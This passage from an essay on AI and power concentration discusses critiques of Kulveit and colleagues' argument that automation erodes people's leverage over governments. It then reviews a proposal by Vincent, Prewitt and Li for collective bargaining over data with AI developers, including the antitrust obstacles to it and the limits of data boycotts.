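One objection is that votes and property don't depend on work. Pensioners produce little that a government needs, yet most democracies treat them very well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no society has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

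Critics also argue that a model that faithfully served its user could warn her about a harmful bill and help her organise against it, which would ease Olson's collective-action problem. That depends on who controls the computing power, and five companies own most of it today. Other critics doubt that s will get close to 1 across the economy, because there will still be tasks that only people can do or that customers want people to do.

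The paper gives no timetable or probability, so it is hard to test. It suggests monitoring how much influence people keep, and labour's share of national income is one obvious measure. For the next few years, the argument is most convincing for groups whose leverage comes from their work. Automation does much less to weaken a town that controls a building site or an attorney general who can sue, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. The more serious risk the paper describes is that these powers would erode later, once officials no longer needed the public.

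### Collective bargaining over data

People who lose the power to withhold work might still be able to withhold information. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over the use of their data.

Vincent and colleagues describe an old economic problem. Once someone has produced information, copying it costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful knowledge from large amounts of text have still let producers earn something. AI removes much of that difficulty. Vincent and colleagues fear that the profits will go to the few companies large enough to exploit everyone's information, and that other people will then have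 little reason to produce any.

The proposal matters for safety because the organisations could negotiate over more than payment, including reporting duties and limits on how a company uses its models. The developer itself would sign the contract, whereas Hollywood writers' contracts are with the studios. If the developer promised yearly outside audits in return for data, the organisation could sue it for breaking that promise, and the duty would pass all four tests.

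American antitrust law is a large obstacle. It exempts employees who bargain together, but freelance writers, photographers and publishers are separate businesses, and competitors generally may not agree on prices or jointly refuse to sell. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, even though they argued that poor defendants would benefit too.

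Vincent and colleagues ask the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to clarify the law or create safe harbours for joint bargaining. Congress did something similar for farmers' cooperatives in 1922. They add that states may be able to help, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a policy that a state has clearly adopted and actively supervises. California could try this without waiting for the federal government. They doubt that ordinary regulation can do enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but the companies could use the same influence against a safe harbour.

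Even if it were legal, a data boycott, like a strike, would lose force to the extent that developers could replace what was withheld. Developers have already collected most of the public internet, and they can train on text generated by other models or buy data from anyone who doesn't take part. If these sources replace 90% of the withheld data, the boycott loses roughly 90% of its force. Fresh news, unpublished research and expert feedback are harder to replace, so the people who produce them have the best chance of making a boycott work.

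They may also prefer money to audits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to change how it tests its models.
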